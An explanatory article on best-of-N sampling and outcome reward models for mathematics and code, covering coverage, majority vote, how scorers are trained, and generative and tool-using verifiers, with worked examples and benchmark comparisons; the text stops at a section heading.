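# Outcome reward models for best-of-N sampling in mathematics and code

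## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes N separate answers to the same problem, a scoring program rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest rating. In mathematics and programming, the ratings often come from an outcome reward model (ORM), a second model trained to estimate whether a finished answer is correct. Its training examples are labelled only by whether the final result was right.

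The method uses more computation to improve accuracy. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and scoring them adds to that. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) distinguishes this parallel use of computation from the serial kind, in which a model works through one longer chain of thought before it answers. In the parallel kind, the system makes several independent attempts and has to pick the best "without knowing the true answer ahead of time", which is the main difficulty.

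### How one model produces different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. If it always took the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, it would give the same answer to the same problem every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw near the start can lead to a different method and result.

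Temperature sets how random the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the usual formula. For a token t with logit u(t), at temperature T,

Pr(t) = exp(u(t) / T) / Σ exp(u(t′) / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the favourite has a probability of about 67% and the least likely token about 9%. Halving the temperature raises the favourite to 87% and leaves the least likely token under 2%. At T = 2 the figures are 51% and 19%. Practitioners often cut off the tail of very improbable tokens as well, because one nonsensical token can ruin a solution that was going well.

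Best-of-N is useful at sampling temperatures where the answers differ from one another but still make sense, and this range varies by problem. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that a model at temperature zero is deterministic once other sources of randomness are removed, so its chance of solving a given problem is either 0 or 1. Sampling it a hundred times then gives the same answer every time. At very high temperatures, the text approaches noise and the chance of a correct solution falls close to zero.

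### Reasoning steps and a final answer

Xiao and Zhu use a word problem to show why models write out their working. John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years. How old is John? A model that answers at once may output 20, because it pairs "twice" with "10". A model that first writes that Mary is now 10 − 3 = 7, and then that John is 2 × 7 = 14, has split the problem into two easy calculations and can use the written result of the first in the second. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. A prompt can bring it out, and developers now also train models to produce it.

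A solution to a mathematics problem has two parts: reasoning steps and a final answer that a program can extract from a closing phrase such as "The answer is 14". Flawed reasoning can still reach the correct answer by luck, and a program that reads only the closing phrase will treat it the same as sound reasoning. In programming, the code takes the place of the reasoning steps, and the closest equivalent to a final answer is what the code does when it runs.

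The model that writes the solutions is the *generator*. One complete sampled answer, with its reasoning or program text, is a *candidate*.

### The best-of-N rule

Write x for the problem, y₁ to y_N for the candidates and s(x, y) for the score of candidate y. Best-of-N returns

ŷ = argmax s(x, y) over y in {y₁, …, y_N},

which is simply the candidate with the highest score. Only the order of the scores counts. Doubling them all, or adding 5 to each, changes nothing. The rule also always produces a winner, even from ten wrong candidates, unless the designer adds a threshold below which the system declines to answer.

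Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, divide the procedure into a generation phase and a selection phase, and each can fail without the other. The generator may never produce a correct candidate, in which case no score can help. Or it may produce one and the score may favour something else. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

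P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists).

### Coverage

The first factor has the name *coverage*, or pass@N in work on code (often with k in place of N). Let p be the probability that a single candidate is correct on one particular problem. If the candidates are independent draws, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

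If a generator is correct one time in five (p = 0.2) and we sample ten solutions (N = 10), the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is therefore about 89%.

The returns diminish quickly. At p = 0.2, the tenth candidate adds 2.7 percentage points to coverage and the twentieth adds 0.3. Harder problems need far more samples to reach the same coverage. Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a problem as −1 / ln(1 − p), the number of samples that brings coverage to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This is between four and five samples when p = 0.2 and about a hundred when p = 0.01. For small p, it is roughly 1/p. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

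The formula applies to one problem at a time. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out the right procedure for a whole benchmark, which is to compute coverage for each problem and then take the average. Putting the average p into the formula overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty, and Iyengar warns against this mistake. For example, if a benchmark has two problems, one with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0, the average p is 0.2, and the formula gives 89% coverage at ten samples. But the first problem has coverage of over 99% and the second has none, so the benchmark's actual coverage is about 50%.

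Nobody knows p exactly either, and researchers have to estimate coverage from a finite pile of samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimator. Draw n candidates, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k candidates that contain no correct one. With 20 candidates, 4 of them correct, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 4368/15504, or about 72%. Using the observed rate of 4/20 as p would give 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

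### What a perfect selector would achieve

*Oracle selection* is an idealized method that returns a correct candidate whenever there is one. Its accuracy equals coverage by definition, so no real selector can have accuracy higher than coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between coverage and a real selector's accuracy the generation-verification gap.

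Random selection is a useful baseline. It is right with probability p however many candidates there are, so in the running example it scores 20% with ten candidates, the same as with one. Any benefit from the other nine has to come from choosing well. A selector that finds a correct candidate in 60% of the cases where one exists would score 0.6 × 0.893, or about 54%. A selector that scores plausible errors above correct answers can do worse than random selection, and drawing more candidates may then lower its accuracy.

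The difficulty of the choice also varies from one draw to the next. At p = 0.2, ten candidates contain two correct ones on average, but in about 27% of draws there is exactly one, and the selector must find it among nine wrong ones. Yano and colleagues build this into their account of success. For each possible number k of correct candidates they take the probability of drawing that many and multiply it by the selector's accuracy when it faces k correct candidates, then add up the results:

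S = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k) A(k).

For an oracle, A(k) is 1 whenever k ≥ 1, so the sum reduces to coverage. For a random pick, A(k) is k/N, so the sum reduces to p. A learned score's A(k) will usually fall between these. Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a selector works well when half the candidates are right but badly when only one is.

### Majority vote

There is a way to choose that needs no score at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, treat each candidate as a pair, a reasoning path and an answer aᵢ, then discard the paths and return the most common answer:

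â = argmax over a of Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues call this self-consistency; *majority vote* is the plainer name, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. The idea behind it is that several correct routes lead to the same place while errors tend to scatter.

Majority vote fails when a wrong answer appears more often than the correct one. Suppose that of ten candidates for the problem about John's age, two end in the correct answer, 14, five end in 20 and three end in other numbers. Majority vote returns 20. An oracle returns 14, and so would best-of-N if its score ranked either of the two correct candidates first. As N grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the generator gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote becomes nearly certain to fail, even while coverage climbs towards 100%.

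Majority vote also needs answers that software can compare. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, and say that extending it to open text would require a way to measure whether two outputs agree. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but programs are harder because two correct programs for the same task seldom have the same text.

### Why a learned scorer is needed

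The choice is easy when a *checker* is available at the moment of answering. A checker is a program that decides correctness by rule and outputs 1 or 0. It may compare a final answer with a reference answer, run a program against a test suite, or verify a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The system can run every candidate through the checker and return one that passes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys* that a gain in coverage then turns directly into a gain in accuracy. This holds as far as the checker is sound. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that answer matchers in mathematics often accept only some valid responses.

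A checker is usually unavailable for a new problem. Someone who already had the reference answer would not need to sample more answers. A programmer who wants a new function can typically provide a description and perhaps a few sample inputs, but the full test suite does not exist yet. A proof checker can't be used on a word problem until someone has translated the problem into formal language, which can be hard.

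*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that sampling from the generator provides coverage, but that telling good candidates from bad ones requires information beyond the fact that they were sampled. Execution, tests, proof checking or a learned reviewer can provide that information. Majority voting uses only how often each answer occurs, so it fails when a wrong answer is the most common.

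Textbook problems and old programming contests come with answers or tests, so a checker can label a generator's attempts at them. A model trained on these labels can then score candidates when the system is used on problems that have no answer key. Its accuracy on new problems has to be tested by experiment.

The meaning of "verifier" varies across the literature. Older papers use it for an outcome reward model, while Iyengar applies it to unit tests, majority votes and reward models. The difference matters in practice because a reward model estimates whether an answer is correct, while a checker applies a rule.

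An outcome reward model learns from one label per candidate solution, and in mathematics that label normally depends only on the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares it with its main alternative, the process reward model (PRM), which learns from labels on individual steps and predicts whether each step is correct.

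## How an outcome reward model is trained and what its score means

The usual way to train an outcome reward model goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They used language models from the GPT-3 family and built GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. The models are now old, but later work still follows much of the procedure.

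### The original recipe

Training has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs. (An epoch is one full pass through the training data.) This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.
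3. Train a second model for one epoch to predict these labels. This is the outcome reward model.

With 7,500 problems, the second stage produces about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read the reasoning. For each test problem, the system samples 100 solutions and selects the one the scorer rates highest. This improved performance on GSM8K about as much as using a generator 30 times larger.

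Cobbe and colleagues deliberately trained the generator for only two epochs. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter generator for up to 100 epochs, the share of test problems it solved with a single answer at temperature zero kept rising for most of the run, but coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. They attribute this drop to the model becoming overconfident after repeated training on the same solutions, which makes its samples more alike and leaves fewer approaches explored. Best-of-N needs variety among the candidates, and so does the scorer's training set, which must contain both right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Because the scorer was a separate model, they could train it without training the generator any further.

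The scorer needs many different problems as well as many solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that with small training sets, using a scorer was no better than plain fine-tuning. They suspect that with few problems, the scorer memorises the answers before it learns any general signs of sound reasoning. All the correct solutions to a training problem end in the same number, so a scorer that memorises that number can predict every label, but this doesn't help it on a new problem.

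### Turning a language model into a scorer

Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in the model's vocabulary for the score and added two parameters, one to scale this token's logit and one to shift it. The other logits still predicted the next token. Two parameters can encode almost nothing, so the scorer's abilities must come almost entirely from the underlying language model.

Later designs differ in how the model produces its score. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model to output a "correct" or "incorrect" token after each step. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) replaces the next-token output with two linear layers that compute a single number. *AceMath* (2024) uses one linear layer, applied to the model's internal representation of the last token.

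Write h for the text that the scorer has read, meaning the problem and some or all of a solution. Write f(h) for its score and z for the label of the whole solution. The original scoring loss at each token position is the squared error

(f(h) − z)².

Cobbe and colleagues added the ordinary next-token loss to this loss with equal weight. They drew half of the training data from the original human-written solutions, so each of those appeared 100 times for every pass through the sampled ones. Neither loss included tokens in the problem statement. The scorer did better with the next-token loss, and it also did slightly better when its training started from the generator's parameters instead of the original pretrained model's. They explain both results by saying that a model that predicts the generator's kind of text well is better at telling good samples of it from bad ones.

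Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, made a negligible difference. The two losses have the same minimum.

### What the score estimates

Suppose that the scorer reads the same text h in many training examples, and that the final answer turns out correct in a fraction q of them. If it outputs f each time, its average squared error is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

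The last term does not depend on f, so the error is smallest when f = q. For cross-entropy, the average loss is −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f). Its slope is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is also zero at f = q. Under either loss, the best possible score is the probability that the final answer is correct, given the text read so far.

For example, suppose ten sampled solutions open with the same line and seven of them reach the correct answer. A score of 0.7 after that line gives an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.30 for a score of 1.

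Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove the same result for squared error. They also point out that the score is a judgement of whether the final answer is correct once the text includes it, and before that a forecast of whether the solution will end in a correct answer.

A finished candidate is either correct or incorrect, so a perfect scorer would give it 1 or 0. A score of 0.8 means that the scorer cannot distinguish the candidate from solutions with similar features in its training data, about 80% of which were correct. A larger or better-trained scorer might detect a feature that divides this group and give the same candidate 0.95 or 0.1.

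Even a perfect scorer would often give a prefix a score between 0 and 1, because the generator can continue it in several ways. The forecast therefore depends on the generator as well as the text. In the earlier problem about John's age, a prefix might end with Mary being 10 − 3 = 7. If one generator goes on to double 7 correctly 95% of the time and another only 60%, the right forecasts for the same correct line are 0.95 and 0.6. For this reason, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, warns against treating a prefix's score as a measure of the prefix's own quality.

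The mix of training examples affects the score too. In Cobbe and colleagues' illustrations, the scores along one correct solution start uncertain and climb as the solution proceeds. They attribute this to the large share of incorrect solutions in the training set. Some developers change the mix on purpose. The generator used for *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solved most training problems, so the developers kept every wrong solution and discarded correct ones until the two groups were the same size. If 80% of a generator's solutions are correct, balancing divides the odds of correctness by four, so the ideal score for a solution with a true 0.8 probability of being correct is 0.5.

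This does not affect best-of-N, because dividing all the odds by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The score's level does matter for some other uses. For example, Uesato and colleagues add up the estimated probabilities of all candidates that share a final answer and choose the answer with the largest total. They also let the system decline to answer when the score is below a threshold.

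### One score at the end or one after every token

An outcome label applies to the whole solution, but the trainer can use it in two ways. An end-only scorer learns to predict the label once, after the last token. A per-token scorer learns to predict the same label after every token, so every token in a failed solution has the target 0, even those in correct opening steps. This target is noisy for any single solution, but over many solutions with similar openings, the labels average out to the forecast q.

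Cobbe and colleagues compared the per-token scorer with the end-only scorer. The per-token scorer learned more slowly, since forecasting from half a solution is harder than judging a complete one, but it performed better in the end and was still improving late in training. The end-only scorer soon began to overfit, meaning that it kept improving on the training examples while its performance on new problems stalled. They suggest that the extra predictions push the scorer to assess the reasoning throughout a solution, whereas an end-only scorer can rely on memorising final answers.

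The next experiment added dropout, a standard protection against overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's internal signals at each training step. With 20% dropout, the end-only scorer improved greatly and reached about the same level as the per-token scorer, which gained only a little. So much of the benefit of scoring every token, at least on GSM8K, seems to have been protection against overfitting, which other methods can also provide.

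*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with newer models, on mathematics and short Python programs. It compares a scorer trained only at the end of a solution with one trained to forecast success after each line. The generator continues from each line several times, and the share of continuations that succeed is the training target for that line. Selecting solutions by the second scorer's final prediction alone sometimes worked much better than selecting with the first scorer. Both final predictions estimate whether the complete solution is correct, so learning to forecast from earlier lines must have helped during training.

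The two kinds of scorer differ much more on unfinished text. An end-only scorer produces a number at every token, but only the last one has a training target, so the earlier ones have no defined meaning. Nikulkov measured the effect on seven reward models of different sizes trained this way. Given two complete answers, they picked the preferred one between 84% and 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each answer, five of the seven scored between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%, and the two largest reached 60%. He then added a training penalty for differences between each token's score and the final score, and another for jumps between neighbouring tokens' scores. With the largest model, accuracy on half-answers rose to 89% and accuracy on complete answers stayed the same. His models learned from general preference data and not from outcome labels, but an end-only ORM would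 have the same problem because it also lacks a training target for earlier tokens. Prefix scores can therefore be used to abandon bad solutions early only if the model is trained to produce them.

*TrajSelector* deals with the noise in copied labels more directly. Its scorer assigns each reasoning step probabilities for three classes, called "right", "wrong" and "buffer". Training pushes the sum of "right" and "buffer" towards 1 if the final answer was correct, and pushes the sum of "wrong" and "buffer" towards 1 if it was incorrect. The scorer can therefore put a bad step in a successful solution into the buffer without a penalty. A candidate's score is the average probability of "right" over its steps. This score is no longer a direct estimate of the probability of success, because the loss constrains only the sums and not how much of each goes to the buffer.

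### How large the scorer has to be

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the scorer separately. A large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer, and scorers remained useful even when far smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the scorer may often rely on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution rather than checking it thoroughly.

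That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. A larger generator also has higher coverage and more correct candidates per problem, which makes the choice easier for the same scorer. The result does show that a developer with limited computation should enlarge the generator first. *TrajSelector* follows this approach, pairing a scorer of 0.6 billion parameters with a generator of 8 billion. The scorer receives the generator's internal representation of each step instead of the text, so it can use computation the generator has already done.

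### Training on pairs

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists cross-entropy as the common choice when each solution has a yes-or-no label. Many open reward models use a different loss, which compares a correct candidate y⁺ with an incorrect candidate y⁻ for the same problem x:

loss = −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here it turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that the first candidate is better. If the correct candidate scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the wrong candidate scores 2 points higher. The size of each correction is proportional to 1 minus the probability assigned to the correct candidate, so pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly by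 a wide margin have little effect on further training. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the loss depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores. Both candidates in a pair answer the same problem, so the general level of the scores can differ from one problem to the next. A score of 5 might be the best among the candidates for one problem and the worst for another.

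What the pairwise score estimates follows from a short calculation. Suppose that, judging by their text, candidate A is correct with probability 0.8 and candidate B with probability 0.5. The chance that A is right and B wrong is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Among pairs like this with exactly one correct member, A is therefore the correct one 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.8, which makes the gap ln 4, or about 1.39. This is the difference between the log-odds of the two candidates. In general, the ideal pairwise score is

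s(x, y) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + c(x),

where q is again the probability that y is correct and c(x) is an arbitrary constant for the problem. Log-odds rise whenever probabilities do, so ideal scorers of the two types would rank the candidates for a problem identically. The pairwise type loses only the absolute level, which best-of-N does not use.

It is unclear whether training a scorer on pairs or as a classifier on individual labels works better in practice. *SemOPT* (2026), which trains a scorer for programs that solve optimisation problems, argues for pairs because each correct program can be matched with several incorrect ones. Four correct and six incorrect programs provide ten labels but 24 pairs. The pairs contain no information beyond the ten labels, though, so any benefit has to come from how the scorer learns from them. *SemOPT* also claims that comparing programs makes the scorer less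 likely to rely on surface patterns. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used both kinds of scorer to choose among 500 candidates and found that those trained as classifiers generally did better. That work was about preferences between answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics and code.

### How open reward models for mathematics and code are trained

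The reward model for Qwen2.5-Math is trained on six solutions per problem, some correct and some incorrect. If k of them are correct, there are k(6 − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and the training loss is the average of the pairwise loss over these pairs. The model scores each solution once and reuses the scores across pairs. With two correct solutions, for example, there are eight pairs, and this takes six scorings instead of the sixteen needed to handle each pair separately. *AceMath* uses the same loss and group size, and starts from a model that its developers had already fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems.

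The labels come from software that compares each final answer with the reference answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which reuses the AceMath data, describes a further stage that ranks the solutions and keeps those with high confidence. This removes some solutions that the software mislabeled and some that reach the correct answer with unresolved errors in their reasoning.

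For code, the label comes from running tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. It trained a generator on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for programs that pass, and kept the programs written during training. Their quality varied widely because the generator improved as it trained. Programs were labelled correct only if they passed every test, and the scorer was trained on these labels with the pairwise loss. *CodeScaler* also added correct-looking programs that the generator had written for a different problem, labelled as incorrect, so that the scorer could not ignore the problem statement. *MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trained its code scorer on attempts collected while the generators were learning, with a reward of 1 only when all tests passed.

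A test suite could provide a finer label, such as the share of tests passed. Zhu and colleagues treated any program that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct. The resulting scorer averaged 42.4% accuracy in best-of-8 selection, compared with 42.9% under the strict rule. The difference is small but in the direction they expected, since a program that passes most tests can still contain a serious mistake.

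Their scorer gave correct programs an average score of 10.9 and incorrect ones 3.8, so its outputs are not probabilities. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. These programs came from the same generator and the same set of problems as the training data, so accuracy on unfamiliar problems may well be lower.

### The scorer reads the steps

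An outcome reward model (ORM) for mathematics normally reads the whole solution, and an ORM for code reads the whole program. The "outcome" in the name refers only to the training label, which does not depend on the steps. The model can use anything in the text that helps predict the label, and a mistake in the second line is often better evidence of a wrong answer than the answer itself.

Uesato and colleagues found signs that their ORM used the steps in a solution. Human annotators had marked the first major mistake in each of 162 solutions, so each step could be labelled by whether the reasoning was correct so far and by whether the final answer was correct. The ORM was trained only to predict whether the final answer was correct, but its predictions agreed with the reasoning labels on 85% of steps and with the final-answer labels on 77%. Part of this gap could reflect how hard it is to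 forecast an outcome from an early step, though they report similar results for the last step alone. They suggest that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the correct answer internally. They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to correct answers.

If the scorer already reads the whole solution, better labels should improve it even with only one label per solution. Lightman et al. tested this by training scorers on identical solutions, labelled either by checking the final answer or by a large process reward model's assessment of the whole solution. Scorers trained on the process reward model's labels were noticeably better at selecting solutions. Lightman et al. attribute the difference to solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct.

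### Five ways to score the same solution

A short solution from Uesato and colleagues shows how an ORM differs from other scorers. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask two times each time he goes out. In the first step, the model correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In the second, it writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct final answer.

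| Scorer | Basis of the score | Treatment of this solution |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A rule that compares the final answer with the reference | Accepts it, because 12 matches |
| Outcome reward model | Past solutions, each labelled by its final answer | In training, the label is 1. As a new candidate, it may lose some score for the garbled second step |
| Process reward model | Past solutions with a label for each step | High score after the first step, low score after the second |
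| Value function | How often the generator succeeds from a given prefix | High forecast after the first step, because only a doubling remains |
| Human-preference reward model | People's choices between pairs of answers | Depends on what people tend to prefer. A clearly worded rival would probably score higher |

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the expected final reward from a given point onwards. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, this is the probability of reaching a correct answer. A per-token ORM learns to predict this probability from each prefix, so it can serve as a value function, but an end-only ORM cannot.

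A process reward model can score a step higher or lower than a value function does. A correct first step towards a problem that the generator almost never solves should get a high process score but a low value. The garbled second step of the face-mask solution should get a low process score, but its value is high because a correct final answer is nearly certain once the text contains "6 × 2 = 12". Uesato and colleagues note that choosing each step by its ORM score therefore favours steps likely to end in a correct answer, while choosing by PRM score favours steps that keep the reasoning free of mistakes.

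A human-preference reward model can differ from a pairwise ORM only in its training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version as a language model with a small linear layer that produces one number, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on chosen and rejected answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a 72-billion-parameter model this way. The preferred answer in an ORM's training pair always has the correct result, whereas people comparing answers may also reward clarity, tone or helpfulness, and may choose a well-written solution with a mistake they didn't notice.

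## Scorers that write out a check before giving a verdict

Most outcome reward models have a scalar head, which outputs a single number after one pass through the candidate, without writing out intermediate results as a generator does. A generative outcome reward model writes an analysis of the candidate and then a verdict such as "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes".

### From an analysis to a score

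Much of the later work follows the design that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) set out in *Generative Verifiers*. Scoring one candidate takes four steps:

1. The prompt contains the problem, the candidate and an instruction to check the solution step by step.
2. The verifier writes an analysis, v.
3. The analysis closes with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the system reads off the probability that the next token is "Yes".
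4. The system samples K analyses in this way and averages the probabilities.

The score is therefore

s(x, y) = (1/K) Σ P(Yes | x, y, vᵢ),

with K = 32 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

One of their examples shows what the analysis can catch. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, and he gets 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution treated $10 as the price of the pair, discounted it to $8, and concluded that Tim saves $42. The correct answer is $34. A scalar ORM gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the pair costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, marked the step as incorrect, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

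The verifier learns by next-token prediction from examples that contain a problem, a solution, an analysis and a verdict. For the mathematics experiments, a language model wrote the analyses, with a reference solution in its prompt to make errors easier to spot. The verifier never receives this reference solution. Zhang and colleagues kept only the analyses whose verdict on the candidate's answer was correct. They also mixed correct solutions into the training data, which improved verification on every task, much as the next-token loss had helped Cobbe and colleagues' scorer.

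Averaging helps because the verdict depends mostly on which analysis the verifier happens to write. Once it has written that a step is wrong, "No" is nearly certain. Suppose the verifier writes 32 analyses. In 24 it finds no mistake and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98, and in the other eight it finds one and gives 0.02. The average is 0.74, but a single analysis would have given either 0.98 or 0.02. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well, which fits this account.

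Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answers "Yes" or "No" without writing an analysis first. It did about as well as a scalar ORM or slightly better, so most of the gain must come from the written analysis and little from using a word as the output. They trained the verifiers only on grade-school problems and tested them on harder mathematics. When choosing among 32 candidates on college mathematics, the scalar ORM reached 53.0% and the generative one 56.1%. On elementary mathematics the two were almost level, at 90.6% and 91.1%.

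On competition problems, the generative verifier matched the scalar ORM's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer candidates. That figure doesn't include the compute used for the checks, and at K = 32 the verifier writes 32 analyses of each candidate.

### Comparing candidates in one prompt

A verifier that reads one candidate at a time can't compare it with the others. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) puts several candidates into one prompt, summarized to save space, and asks a reasoning model to compare them and output the number of the best one. The models used already write long chains of thought and received no special training for this task.

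About 16 candidates fit in the prompt, so larger sets need a knockout tournament. For 64 candidates, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then chooses among the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds, while a tournament of pairs would take 63 comparisons in six rounds. Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

The test set had 256 problems from American mathematics competitions, with 64 candidates for each from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Majority vote solved 68.4% of the problems, and coverage was 85.2%. Qwen2.5-Math's 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model solved only 66.8%, which Toshniwal and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its training data and QwQ's solutions. When QwQ checked its own candidates one at a time, the result was 69.1%. One GenSelect tournament reached 72.1%, and a vote over eight tournaments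 reached 73.4%, closing about 30% of the gap between majority vote and coverage.

Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to language models being better at comparing solutions than at judging them one at a time. But the prompt also has the model group solutions by final answer, which shows how common each answer is. A verifier that reads candidates separately lacks this information, so some of GenSelect's advantage over it could come from something close to voting.

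### A verifier that runs code

A written check can contain the same arithmetic errors as a written solution. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave their verifier a Python interpreter, which it can call up to three times per check. The verifier plans the check, examines the steps one by one and then gives a verdict. It does this twice for each candidate, once forwards from the problem's premises and once backwards from the final answer. The score is the average probability of "True" over the two passes.

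The developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 15,000 example checks, then applied reinforcement learning on 50,000 more problems and solutions. The reward was 1 when the verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise.

For each problem, every scorer chose from the same 128 candidates generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH500 and AIME24 contain competition problems, and Gaokao2023 comes from the Chinese university entrance exam.

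| Scorer | Kind | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Outcome-level, scalar | 46.6 | 73.4 | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Outcome-level, scalar | 50.8 | 86.3 | 39.0 | 36.7 |
| InternLM2-20B-RM | Outcome-level, scalar | 53.6 | 89.8 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Outcome-level, scalar | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outcome-level, scalar | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
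| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process-level | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | Written check | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| *AgentV-RL* verifier, 4B | Written check with Python | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

*AgentV-RL* claims a lead of 25.2 points over the best outcome-level model, but this figure compares it with Skywork on MATH500. INF-ORM scored higher than Skywork there, and the lead over INF-ORM is 23.6 points. Prompting the untrained Qwen3-4B to write a check accounts for 17 of those points, the planned two-way check and its training add five, and Python adds the last 1.6. On GSM8K, which is much easier, the verifier leads INF-ORM by only 1.8 points and scores below the process reward model.

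The outcome-level scorers in the table learned from preferences between answers, which makes them weak stand-ins for an ORM trained on correct and incorrect solutions. The table therefore probably overstates how much a written check improves on such an ORM. It also has no row for majority vote, and the 13-point lead over INF-ORM on AIME24 amounts to only four of 30 problems.

The only test on programs measured something different. Given single attempts at LiveCodeBench problems, the trained verifier judged 70.9% of them correctly, against 57.1% for the untrained Qwen3-4B. (Another kind of verifier for programs writes its own tests.)

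The two passes together take 8,349 tokens per candidate on average, compared with 2,560 for the untrained model's check. Checking 128 candidates with both passes therefore takes more than a million tokens per problem. Each candidate could be at most 4,096 tokens long.

### Checking against further sampling

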